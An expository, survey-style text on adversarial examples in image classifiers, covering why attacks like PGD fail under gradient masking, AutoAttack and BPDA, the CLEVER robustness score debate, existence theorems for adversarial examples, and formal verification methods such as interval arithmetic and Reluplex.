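An attack can fail just because a network's scores are large. Suppose we multiply every score by 100, so that 5, 2 and 1 become 500, 200 and 100. The network makes the same decisions, but the softmax now gives the second class a probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, which float32 rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights the slope of each score by that class's probability (minus 1 for the correct class). Every weight is now zero, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction.

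Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. They tested a published CIFAR-10 network that seemed robust and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the network's decisions, and PGD then found many more adversarial examples.

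They therefore designed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, called the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a score before the softmax). For a correctly classified input, it is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give −3/4, and so do scores of 500, 200 and 100.

Croce and Hein also made the step size of PGD automatic. Their version, APGD, begins with a step size of twice the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best value has stopped improving. AutoAttack combines two runs of this method with two older attacks.

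| Part of AutoAttack | What it optimizes | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, first version | Cross-entropy loss within the radius | Gradients |
| APGD, second version | Difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients |
| FAB | Length of the change, using linear estimates of the boundary | Gradients |
| Square Attack | Lead of the correct class, using random changes to square patches | Scores only, up to 5,000 queries |

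AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Most of the original evaluations had used PGD or a weaker attack, which failed to find many of the adversarial examples that existed.

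### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The absolute-value network has a score of −1 at x = 0, so it assigns the negative class. For a radius of 1.2, the input 1.1 is an adversarial example because it lies within the radius and its score, 0.1, is positive.

If PGD starts at x = 0, it never finds the adversarial example. Both hidden units receive an input of zero there, and standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The gradient and its sign are therefore zero, so PGD stays at x = 0 however many steps it takes. An evaluator could truthfully report that a thousand iterations of PGD found no adversarial example.

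A random start cures this particular failure. From 0.3 the attack sees the score rising to the right and follows it to 1.2, and from −0.3 it goes left to −1.2. But a small change to the network makes random starts unreliable too:

score = ReLU(x − 0.9) + ReLU(−x − 0.9) − 0.1.

This score is also negative between −1 and 1 and positive outside, so the adversarial examples are the same as before. But its slope is zero between −0.9 and 0.9, which is three quarters of the ball. Ten random starts would all land there about 6% of the time. With thousands of pixels, the flat region could fill almost the whole ball.

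An attack can also fail because of its loss function, even when the gradient is good. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the other two classes score 2 and 1. One change to the input gives scores of 3, 0 and 0, and another gives 4, 4.5 and 1. An attacker who tries only to lower the correct class's score will choose the first change, but only the second changes the decision. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect optimizer might miss the adversarial examples. They found this fault in several published evaluations.

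### Masked gradients and broken defenses

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help find them. The designer may cause it deliberately or by accident. Rounding each pixel before it enters the network is enough to cause it, because the rounded value jumps at certain thresholds and is constant between them, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

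Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knows the whole network, and none came with a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, using a different technique for each kind of masking.

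- Some defenses contain a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attack runs this step normally when it computes the scores but replaces it with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If rounding barely changes the image, the approximation can simply be the identity, with slope 1. They named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).
- Other defenses alter the image or the network at random, so each gradient reflects a single random draw. The attack averages the gradient over many draws.
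- Some defenses repeatedly process the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through all the repetitions. The attack searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that it can skip the repeated processing.

The approximate gradient in BPDA does not weaken the result, because the attacker uses it only to search for an input and then tests that input on the real network, rounding included.

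Under these attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defenses. The other three kept 5%, 9% and 55%. One of the two defenses that did not rely on masking was Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples that PGD finds during training. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues did not overturn its original claims, but the 47% is accuracy under particular attacks, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

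Athalye and colleagues also list some checks for gradient masking. A single-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger radius should lead to more successes. With no limit on the radius, an attack should always succeed, because it can turn the image into one of another class. If any check fails, something is wrong with the attack. But they acknowledge that a network may pass every check and still mask its gradients.

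*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) notes that researchers who suspect gradient masking usually have to design a new attack for that network, which takes time and may not be straightforward. It proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and looking for a metric that would reveal it without a special attack. Evaluators could use such a metric to decide when to distrust a failed attack, but it would not show that an adversarial example exists.

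Adaptive attacks are designed to target a particular defense. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defenses were evaluated with such attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they studied from leading conferences, sometimes reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network.

They did so without new techniques. In most cases they made the attack simpler than the one in the original paper, choosing a better loss and applying ordinary gradient descent to the whole defense or to the component that mattered. One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points. For losses that are hard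 to differentiate, they found that comparing only scores or decisions at different inputs can work better than gradient descent.

Weak attacks also undermined some attempts to strengthen defenses by adding adversarial training. If the attack used in training often misses adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist them. Several defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

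Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to run without tuning, but they present it only as a minimum test for new defenses, so the two positions are closer than they sound. A defense that fails the test needs no further study, but one that passes still needs an attack designed around its particular components, especially if they are unusual.

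*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench covers more than 120 defended models and lists two figures for each, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, which takes stronger attacks into account. Both figures measure accuracy under attack. For a given network and radius, the best known accuracy may fall when someone invents a better attack, but it should never rise, because the adversarial examples already found still count against the network.

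### Why random noise rarely finds them

Random sampling needs no gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it. But a random change is spread over every direction in the space, and usually only a small part of it points toward the boundary. In n dimensions, a random change of length δ typically moves the input only about δ/√n in any given direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and √3072 is about 55, so noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary typically covers less than a fifth of that distance.

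Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove an upper limit on the chance of success. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, then a point drawn at random from the ball of radius δ around the input lands on the other side with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

Suppose a classifier uses a linear score. For a CIFAR-10 image, random noise ten times as large as the distance to the decision boundary has about a one in ten million chance of crossing it. For noise twice as large as that distance, the chance is less than 10⁻¹⁹². An attack that follows the gradient of the score finds the direction to the boundary in one step.

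Sutton and colleagues also tested trained networks by trying 2,000 random changes on each image that had a known adversarial example. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images for which at least one change altered the network's classification, as a median over several two-class problems.

| Maximum length of the noise, relative to the known adversarial change | Images misclassified at least once |
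|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

For ResNet50, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the figure at ten times the length was only 2.5%, although an attack had succeeded on 94% of the images.

Random noise succeeded far more often on CIFAR-10 than the formula allows. At ten times the length, 2,000 attempts should have succeeded on at most about 0.02% of the images. Either the boundary curves toward the image in places, or the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary. An overestimate of about 60% would be enough to explain the observed 40.57%. The formula explains why noise is a poor way to search, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the search will fail on a real network.

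In the 2013 experiments on MNIST, Gaussian noise about five times as large as the optimized changes caused two small networks to misclassify at most 5% of the images.

Noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial examples during training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of size 0.25, then attacked them with fast gradient sign perturbations of the same size. The error rate was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

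### CLEVER, an estimate that resembles a bound

Attacks give upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, but certificates need lower bounds. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score meant to estimate a lower bound without attacking the network. It starts from Hein and Andriushchenko's formula, which gives a certified radius if we know the local Lipschitz constant of the margin between the predicted class's score and each other class's score.

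CLEVER estimates each constant from samples. It draws 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, calculates the norm of the gradient of the lead at each one, and keeps the largest norm. It repeats this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from about half a million gradients. The true local constant is probably larger than any of them, so CLEVER estimates how much larger.

CLEVER does this using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima of large samples. If such maxima, suitably rescaled, approach a limiting distribution as the samples grow, that distribution must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses its upper end as the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

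Weng and colleagues tested the fit and found that, for nearly all images, the maxima were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution. This is weaker support than it seems, because the test compares the curve with sampled values, while CLEVER depends on where the curve ends, which is usually beyond all of them. A small, very steep region that no sample reached would not affect the data.

A true lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot exceed the distance to a known one. Weng and colleagues checked their CLEVER scores, which estimate such a bound, against Carlini and Wagner's attack on three ImageNet networks. For Inception-v3, the l2 score was too high on 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the class the attack aimed for. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, it was too high on at most 4%. They say that the excess was fairly small and that the estimates were accurate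 for most images. This makes CLEVER a plausible way to compare networks, but a user cannot tell whether the score for a particular image is too high.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built an example where the error is enormous. He put a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost surely miss. CLEVER therefore estimates a slope of zero, as if the network were constant, even though the staircase barely changes the network's decisions.

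With the absolute-value network at x = 1.5, for example, the boundary would still be about 0.5 away, but CLEVER would estimate a Lipschitz constant of zero. It would then return its highest possible score, the radius of the sampling ball, which Weng and colleagues set to 5.

CLEVER is intended only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase function has none. Goodfellow avoids this problem by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up one millionth of the input range, their slope is a million times the original one, and half a million random samples miss all of them about 60% of the time. When that happens, CLEVER underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overestimates the network's robustness. A true Lipschitz bound for this network would have to be at least a million, so it would be correct but certify almost nothing.

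He adds that ordinary rounding can have a similar effect, because a sigmoid unit with a very large input has a slope so close to zero that the computer stores it as zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so someone who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the calculation has failed.

Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes an input. It uses the scores before the softmax, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients. It also samples many points, which helps it escape small regions where the gradient is masked. If the network contains a staircase, the designer can use BPDA to treat the staircase as the identity.

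They tried this on 100 images with DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier. When the rival was the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after they reduced each color value to three bits, and 0.115 after they compressed the images as JPEGs. Neither form of masking raised the score, so the repair worked in both cases.

The reply works well for a staircase that the designer knows about, but not for masking that nobody has noticed, and it does not answer Goodfellow's main objection. An attacker who uses BPDA can check every input the search proposes by running it through the real network. A CLEVER score computed with BPDA is an estimate for a slightly different network, and no similar check can confirm it. An attack can at most refute the score, as Carlini and Wagner's attack did for up to a quarter of the images on Inception-v3, an ordinary network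 with no masking defense.

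## Proving existence without a search

Facts about a network can prove that an adversarial example exists even if no attack has found one. They must show that the score falls far enough to change sign, which a Lipschitz bound does not do.

### A slope that stays steep

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) relies on two facts: the gradient of the score at an input x is large compared with the score, and the gradient hardly changes over the distance to the boundary.

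Suppose the score at x is f, a positive number, and the gradient there has length G. Suppose also that the gradient at every nearby point differs from the one at x by a vector of length at most κG, where κ is less than 1. In the direction of the gradient at x, the slope is G at x itself and at least G − κG nearby. If we move x a distance t in the opposite direction, the score is therefore at most

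f − (1 − κ)G · t,

which reaches zero at t = f/((1 − κ)G). The decision boundary is no farther away than that, provided the limit on the gradient holds along the whole path.

With f = 2, G = 10 and κ = 0.2, the slope never drops below 8, so the boundary lies within 2/8 = 0.25. The gradient's length is also at most 12 in this region, which certifies that no input closer than 2/12, about 0.167, changes the decision. The Lipschitz bound of 12 alone gives this certificate but no upper limit on the distance to the boundary. Under that bound alone, the score at a distance of 0.25 could be anywhere from −1 to 5.

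For a smooth score, a limit on curvature can also prove that an adversarial example exists. Suppose the score at the input is f, its gradient there has length G, and the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance. After a step of length t against the gradient, the score is at most f − Gt + Ht²/2. This bound reaches zero if G² ≥ 2fH. With f = 2, G = 10 and H = 8, it reaches zero at t = 0.22. With H = 30, the score might never reach zero. For example, 2 − 10t + 15t² has the same starting value and slope but never falls below 1/3.

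The harmless steep scores from earlier fail the condition. The score 2 + 100 · ReLU(x − 3) has a slope of 100 just to the right of x = 3, but its slope is zero below 3. The slope of 2 + sin(1000x) changes sign every few thousandths of a unit in x.

For one network, it is easier to take the step and run the network on the result, much as the fast gradient sign method does. The condition is more useful for proving something about a family of networks that nobody has run.

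### Random networks

The best-studied family consists of networks with random weights, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution as they often are before training. The theorems prove only that a small change to the input reverses such a network's decision. Because the network is untrained, its original decision was not correct in any useful sense.

For a linear score w · x, the distance from x to the boundary is |w · x|/‖w‖, which is the length of x times the absolute cosine of its angle to w. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, that cosine is typically about 1/√d, so a change of length about ‖x‖/√d is enough to reach the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this is about 1.8% of the image's length.

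The first part of the argument also applies to a ReLU network without biases. The network's score equals the dot product of x with the gradient at x, and Bartlett and colleagues show that the direction of this gradient is uniformly random. The ratio f/G is therefore about ‖x‖/√d again. The proof must also show that the gradient stays nearly constant on the way to the boundary, even though ReLUs switch on and off along the path. In wide layers, each unit contributes little and few units switch, so the total change in the gradient is small.

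Their theorem fixes the number of layers and the input x, then draws the weights at random. The narrowest layer, counting the input, must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest. With probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient then reverses the sign, and its length relative to x is at most

c · √(log(1/δ)/d).

The number c grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem describes what happens as d becomes large and does not give a useful radius for a deep network of ordinary size.

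Earlier results covered fewer architectures. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in random two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covered activations other than ReLU and removed the restrictions on width.

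Convolutional networks are harder to analyze because they reuse the same random filters across the image. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) show that adversarial examples exist within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d if most entries of the input are not close to zero. They prove that the score is at most a, and that the gradient has length at least C and changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers the score at a rate of at least 2C/3, for a total of at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The theorem holds with probability at least 0.95 for a fixed number of layers whose widths do not grow too much. It requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they conjecture that a similar proof would work for it.

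### The constants of random networks

These theorems concern one fixed input, whereas the Lipschitz constant covers every input. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that a random ReLU network with one hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant of order √d. They scale the weights so that an input of length 1 typically gets a score of about 1, at least when the biases are zero. The exact constant therefore certifies a radius of order 1/√d around a typical input. The existence theorems put an adversarial example at a distance of the same order, so for these networks the certified radius has the same order as the distance to the decision boundary.

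For deeper networks, their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap for sufficiently wide networks without biases. With L hidden layers, the l2 constant is of order √(d · (1 + ln L)), so going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this estimate by only about 1.8. The same change multiplies the product bound by more than 11,000, because each of the nine extra layers contributes a factor of about 2.8, the largest singular value of a large square matrix with these random weights.

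Geuchen and colleagues call a large Lipschitz constant "indicative" of adversarial examples, but very deep random networks are a counterexample. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is at least d³ and the widths lie in a suitable range, then with probability at least 0.9 the score is almost the same for every input of length 1. For large d, all these inputs then get the same class, so there are no adversarial examples. Yet a theorem by Dirksen and colleagues shows that such networks have a larger Lipschitz constant than shallow random networks. The score rises and falls steeply over tiny distances but never comes near zero. These networks are impractical, since d³ is about 480 million layers for an MNIST image.

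### Does this reach trained networks?

Training changes the weights, so none of these theorems applies directly to a trained classifier. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behavior that their proof relies on. Geuchen and colleagues mention existence results for two special cases, neither of which covers an ordinary deep image classifier. One is "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. The other is networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

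Near-linearity is not harmful by itself. For example, if the score is 2 and its gradient is constant with length 1, the boundary is 2 away. Bartlett and colleagues cite two training methods that handle near-linearity differently. Madry and colleagues regard local near-linearity as a cause of adversarial examples and try to remove it, while Qin and colleagues keep it and train the network to withstand a single gradient step. If the score is almost linear near an input, and the input withstands the best single step, it should also withstand a longer search.

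### Theorems for every classifier

Other existence theorems assume that the data are spread out, but make no assumptions about the network. They use the fact that when a space has many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any boundary that divides the space into large parts.

Suppose every pixel value in an image is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, like television static. A classifier labels the image "bright" if the average value exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. With n pixel values, the l2 distance from the image to the boundary is the absolute value of the sum of all (xᵢ − 0.5), divided by √n. This distance is typically about √(1/12), or 0.29, whatever n is. Two such images with 3,072 pixel values are typically about 23 apart, so nearly every image is very close to the boundary by comparison.

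An isoperimetric inequality shows that no other division does much better. If a set fills at least half the cube, the points within ε of it fill all but a fraction of at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, apply this to a class c that the classifier assigns to at most half the cube. The inputs assigned to other classes fill at least the other half, so few points are more than ε away from all of them. Let U be the highest probability density of class c, compared with a density of 1 for uniform data. A random input from class c is then misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

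1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. The theorem holds for every classifier, including one with a 1-Lipschitz score. In the l-infinity norm, the formula is the same but much less useful, because every image in the cube is within distance 1 of every other image.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about U. Suppose the images of one class use only half of each pixel's range and are uniform within it. With 3,072 values per image, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 18. That is more than the typical distance between two random images of that class, which is about 11, so the theorem no longer shows that a small change is enough to cause a misclassification.

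Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a different assumption. They suppose that a generator g turns a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers into an image, and that g has Lipschitz constant L. This constant belongs to the source of the images, not to the classifier. If no class covers more than half of the images, the fraction with an adversarial example within η is at least

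1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If we scale the images to the same average length as the Gaussian vectors, about √d, then 2L is small by comparison whenever d is large and L is moderate. The generator can produce the altered images in this theorem, so an attacker does not have to leave the distribution of natural images.

They trained generators with d = 100 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 and estimated how smooth the generators were. The table compares two distances, both given as fractions of the average image length: the distance within which at least a quarter of the images must have an adversarial example, according to the theorem, and the distance at which an attack changed the decision for a quarter of them.

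| Data and classifier | Theorem, any classifier | Attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 0.36 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.0020 |

The attack needed changes 26 to 500 times smaller than those in the theorem. The theorem therefore does not explain why these networks are so fragile, and it does not rule out much more robust ones.

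It is doubtful that real images satisfy either assumption. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and U may be enormous or even infinite. A smooth generator also has to pass through intermediate images between classes. If real images leave gaps there, a realistic generator must jump from one class to another, and a classifier can put its boundary in the gap. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human vision, so if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a high-dimensional input.

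Shafahi and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own theorem. They enlarge MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but the lengths of the images and the size of the changes needed to fool the best possible classifier both grow by a factor of b, so higher dimension alone does not make the classifier more fragile. CIFAR-10 has almost as many dimensions as MNIST enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, yet its classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's images, but acknowledge that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images.

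### The universal law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of models that fit noisy data to below the noise level. Suppose each label is 1 or −1 and is wrong 10% of the time. The best prediction that ignores the noise is 0.8 or −0.8, with an average squared error of 0.36. A model whose training error is clearly below 0.36 must have memorized some of the noise.

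The theorem considers n independent training inputs with d coordinates and a model with p parameters of reasonable size. It also assumes isoperimetry, meaning that the output of any function with Lipschitz constant L rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. Gaussian data and uniform data on a sphere have this property at a suitable scale. With high probability, every model of this kind that fits the data below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

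√(nd/p),

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and on how far the error is below it.

The main idea of the proof is to estimate the probability that one fixed function fits random labels. The function would have to be near 1 at some inputs and near −1 at others, but isoperimetry limits the probability of at least one of these values to about exp(−d/L²). The probability of fitting all n labels is then about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

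On MNIST, which has 60,000 training inputs of 784 coordinates each, a model with 60,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 28. A constant near 1 would require about 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a lower "effective" dimension for real images. They estimate that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but call this estimate highly speculative.

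Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness, because the law only rules out small Lipschitz constants for small models. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a type of model that remains fragile however many parameters it has. It also proves versions of the law for several outputs and for some kinds of dependent data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, but its bound for models with bounded weights is only of order √(n/p), without the factor √d.

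### Why the law does not locate an adversarial example

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, like the exact constant, does not show where the score is steep or whether the decision changes there. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all its training data and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. Such a function can be almost flat at nearly every input and steep only in a tiny part of the space.

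For example, suppose the inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, every true label is positive, and a few training labels are wrong. A model could output 1 everywhere except within 0.01 of a wrongly labeled training input, where the score falls steadily to −1 at that input. This model fits every training label, and its Lipschitz constant is 2/0.01 = 200. It has adversarial examples, because the score is negative within 0.005 of each wrongly labeled input. But a new random input is almost certainly more than 1 away from all the wrongly labeled inputs, so it is more than 0.99 from the decision boundary. Making the dips in the score narrower would increase the constant without limit, while leaving fewer inputs with an adversarial example nearby.

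Bartlett and colleagues make the same criticism of the law, writing that a large constant "does not suffice to explain the prevalence of adversarial examples". An explanation also has to describe how the score behaves around typical inputs.

A version for classifiers comes closer to proving existence, because it bounds the distance to the decision boundary directly. Peter reports a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues about classifiers that fit n training examples perfectly and come from a finite collection. Let p be the logarithm of the collection's size. If p is at least n, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). At least half of all inputs must be within twice that average distance of the boundary, since otherwise the average would be higher. So when p is much smaller than n√d, many inputs are close to a decision boundary, but the result does not show which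 ones.

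## Verifying a trained network

A verifier tries to prove that a trained network's decision stays the same within a given radius of an input. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the network's scores can change but does not identify which scores the network can produce. Most verifiers instead track the whole ball of inputs through the layers to determine which output scores are possible. This often proves stability when the Lipschitz bound is too large to do so.

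### Three possible answers

- Proved stable: no input in the ball changes the decision.
- Witness found: the verifier returns an input in the ball that gets a different class.
- Unknown: the verifier has neither a proof nor a witness.

A verifier is sound if every answer it gives other than "unknown" is correct. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always reaches such an answer. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. Complete verifiers normally run with a time limit, so they also return "unknown" if they run out of time.

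By these definitions, a Lipschitz bound is a sound but incomplete verifier, which returns "unknown" when the margin is too small. An "unknown" from this or any other verifier does not show whether an adversarial example exists. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it.

A complete verifier can measure the boundary distance by bisection. Around x = 3 in the absolute-value network, suppose we know only that this distance is between 0 and 5. A test at radius 2.5 finds a witness, and one at 1.25 proves stability, so the distance is between 1.25 and 2.5. After ten tests, the range is about 0.005 wide.

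### Interval arithmetic

The simplest verifier applies interval arithmetic to the scores instead of their slopes. For a weighted sum, it combines the ends of the ranges according to the signs of the weights. If x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ is between 1 and 2, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ is between −6 and −1. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

For the absolute-value network at x = 3, a radius of 1.5 allows inputs between 1.5 and 4.5. The first hidden unit outputs values in the same range, and the second outputs 0. The score is therefore between 0.5 and 3.5, which proves that the prediction is stable within this radius. The product bound certifies a radius of only 1 at this input.

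At x = 0 with radius 0.8, the input is between −0.8 and 0.8, and each hidden unit outputs between 0 and 0.8. Interval arithmetic gives scores from −1 to 0.6, so these bounds don't show whether the sign changes. A score of 0.6 would require x to be 0.8 for one unit and −0.8 for the other. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same x.

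Splitting the range on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 0.8, the second unit outputs 0 and the score is between −1 and −0.2. The other half gives the same range by symmetry. The score is negative in both halves, so the decision is stable.

With a radius of 1.2, the half where x is positive gives scores from −1 to 0.2. The verifier can run the network at the upper end, x = 1.2, and confirm that the score is 0.2. This input is a witness, which PGD misses if it starts at x = 0.

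### The triangle

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose a ReLU's input z is between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its graph runs flat along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0), then rises to (u, u). A straight line between the two ends of the graph closes a triangle, which contains the whole graph. The output y then satisfies three inequalities:

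y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is called a relaxation because it also contains points that are not on the graph. It replaces the bent line with a convex region, which linear programming can handle efficiently. If the worst score in the relaxed problem keeps its sign, the network is stable. Otherwise, the worst point may be one that no input produces, so the answer is "unknown".

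For the absolute-value network at x = 0 with radius 0.8, the third inequality gives

y₁ ≤ (x + 0.8)/2 and y₂ ≤ (0.8 − x)/2.

Adding them cancels x and gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.8, so the score is at most −0.2. This bound is exact, and finding it required no splitting.

Large networks have too many units for ordinary linear programming, so fast verifiers bound each unit with only one upper and one lower line. They write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, replace each output with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of its weight, and repeat this layer by layer until only the input variables remain. The worst value of the resulting linear expression over a ball is easy to calculate. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that many published verifiers, including CROWN and DeepPoly,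 work this way.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. For the lower line, y ≥ az is valid for any slope a between 0 and 1. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the best final bound. The search may stop at a poor choice, but the bound is still valid because every slope in that range gives a correct inequality.

A network with two inputs shows where the triangle falls short:

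score = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At (0, 0) the score is 2.5. Within an l-infinity radius of 1, each unit's input is between −2 and 2. Replacing both outputs with their upper lines gives a score of at least

2.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − x₁,

which falls to −0.5 at x₁ = 1. The real score never falls below 0.5 in this ball, so the network is stable but the triangle can't prove it. The table shows how far each method gets as the radius r grows.

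| Method | Lowest score it allows | Largest radius it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2.5 − 4r | 0.625 |
| Triangle | 2.5 − 3r | about 0.83 |
| Exact calculation | 2.5 − 2r | 1.25 |

### Exact methods

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming, to networks with ReLUs. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property being checked. If it finds one, the property fails, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds.

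For the absolute-value network at x = 0 with radius 0.8, the solver checks whether any x between −0.8 and 0.8 gives y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1. It may ignore the ReLUs at first and propose x = 0, y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0. This violates the first ReLU, because ReLU(0) is 0, not 1. Lowering y₁ to 0 makes the sum too small, and raising x to 1 puts x out of range.

If such repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits on the unit and checks the active and inactive cases separately. If the first unit is active, then x is at least 0, so y₁ = x and y₂ = 0. The sum is then at most 0.8, which is too small for a witness. The inactive case fails in the same way, so there is no witness.

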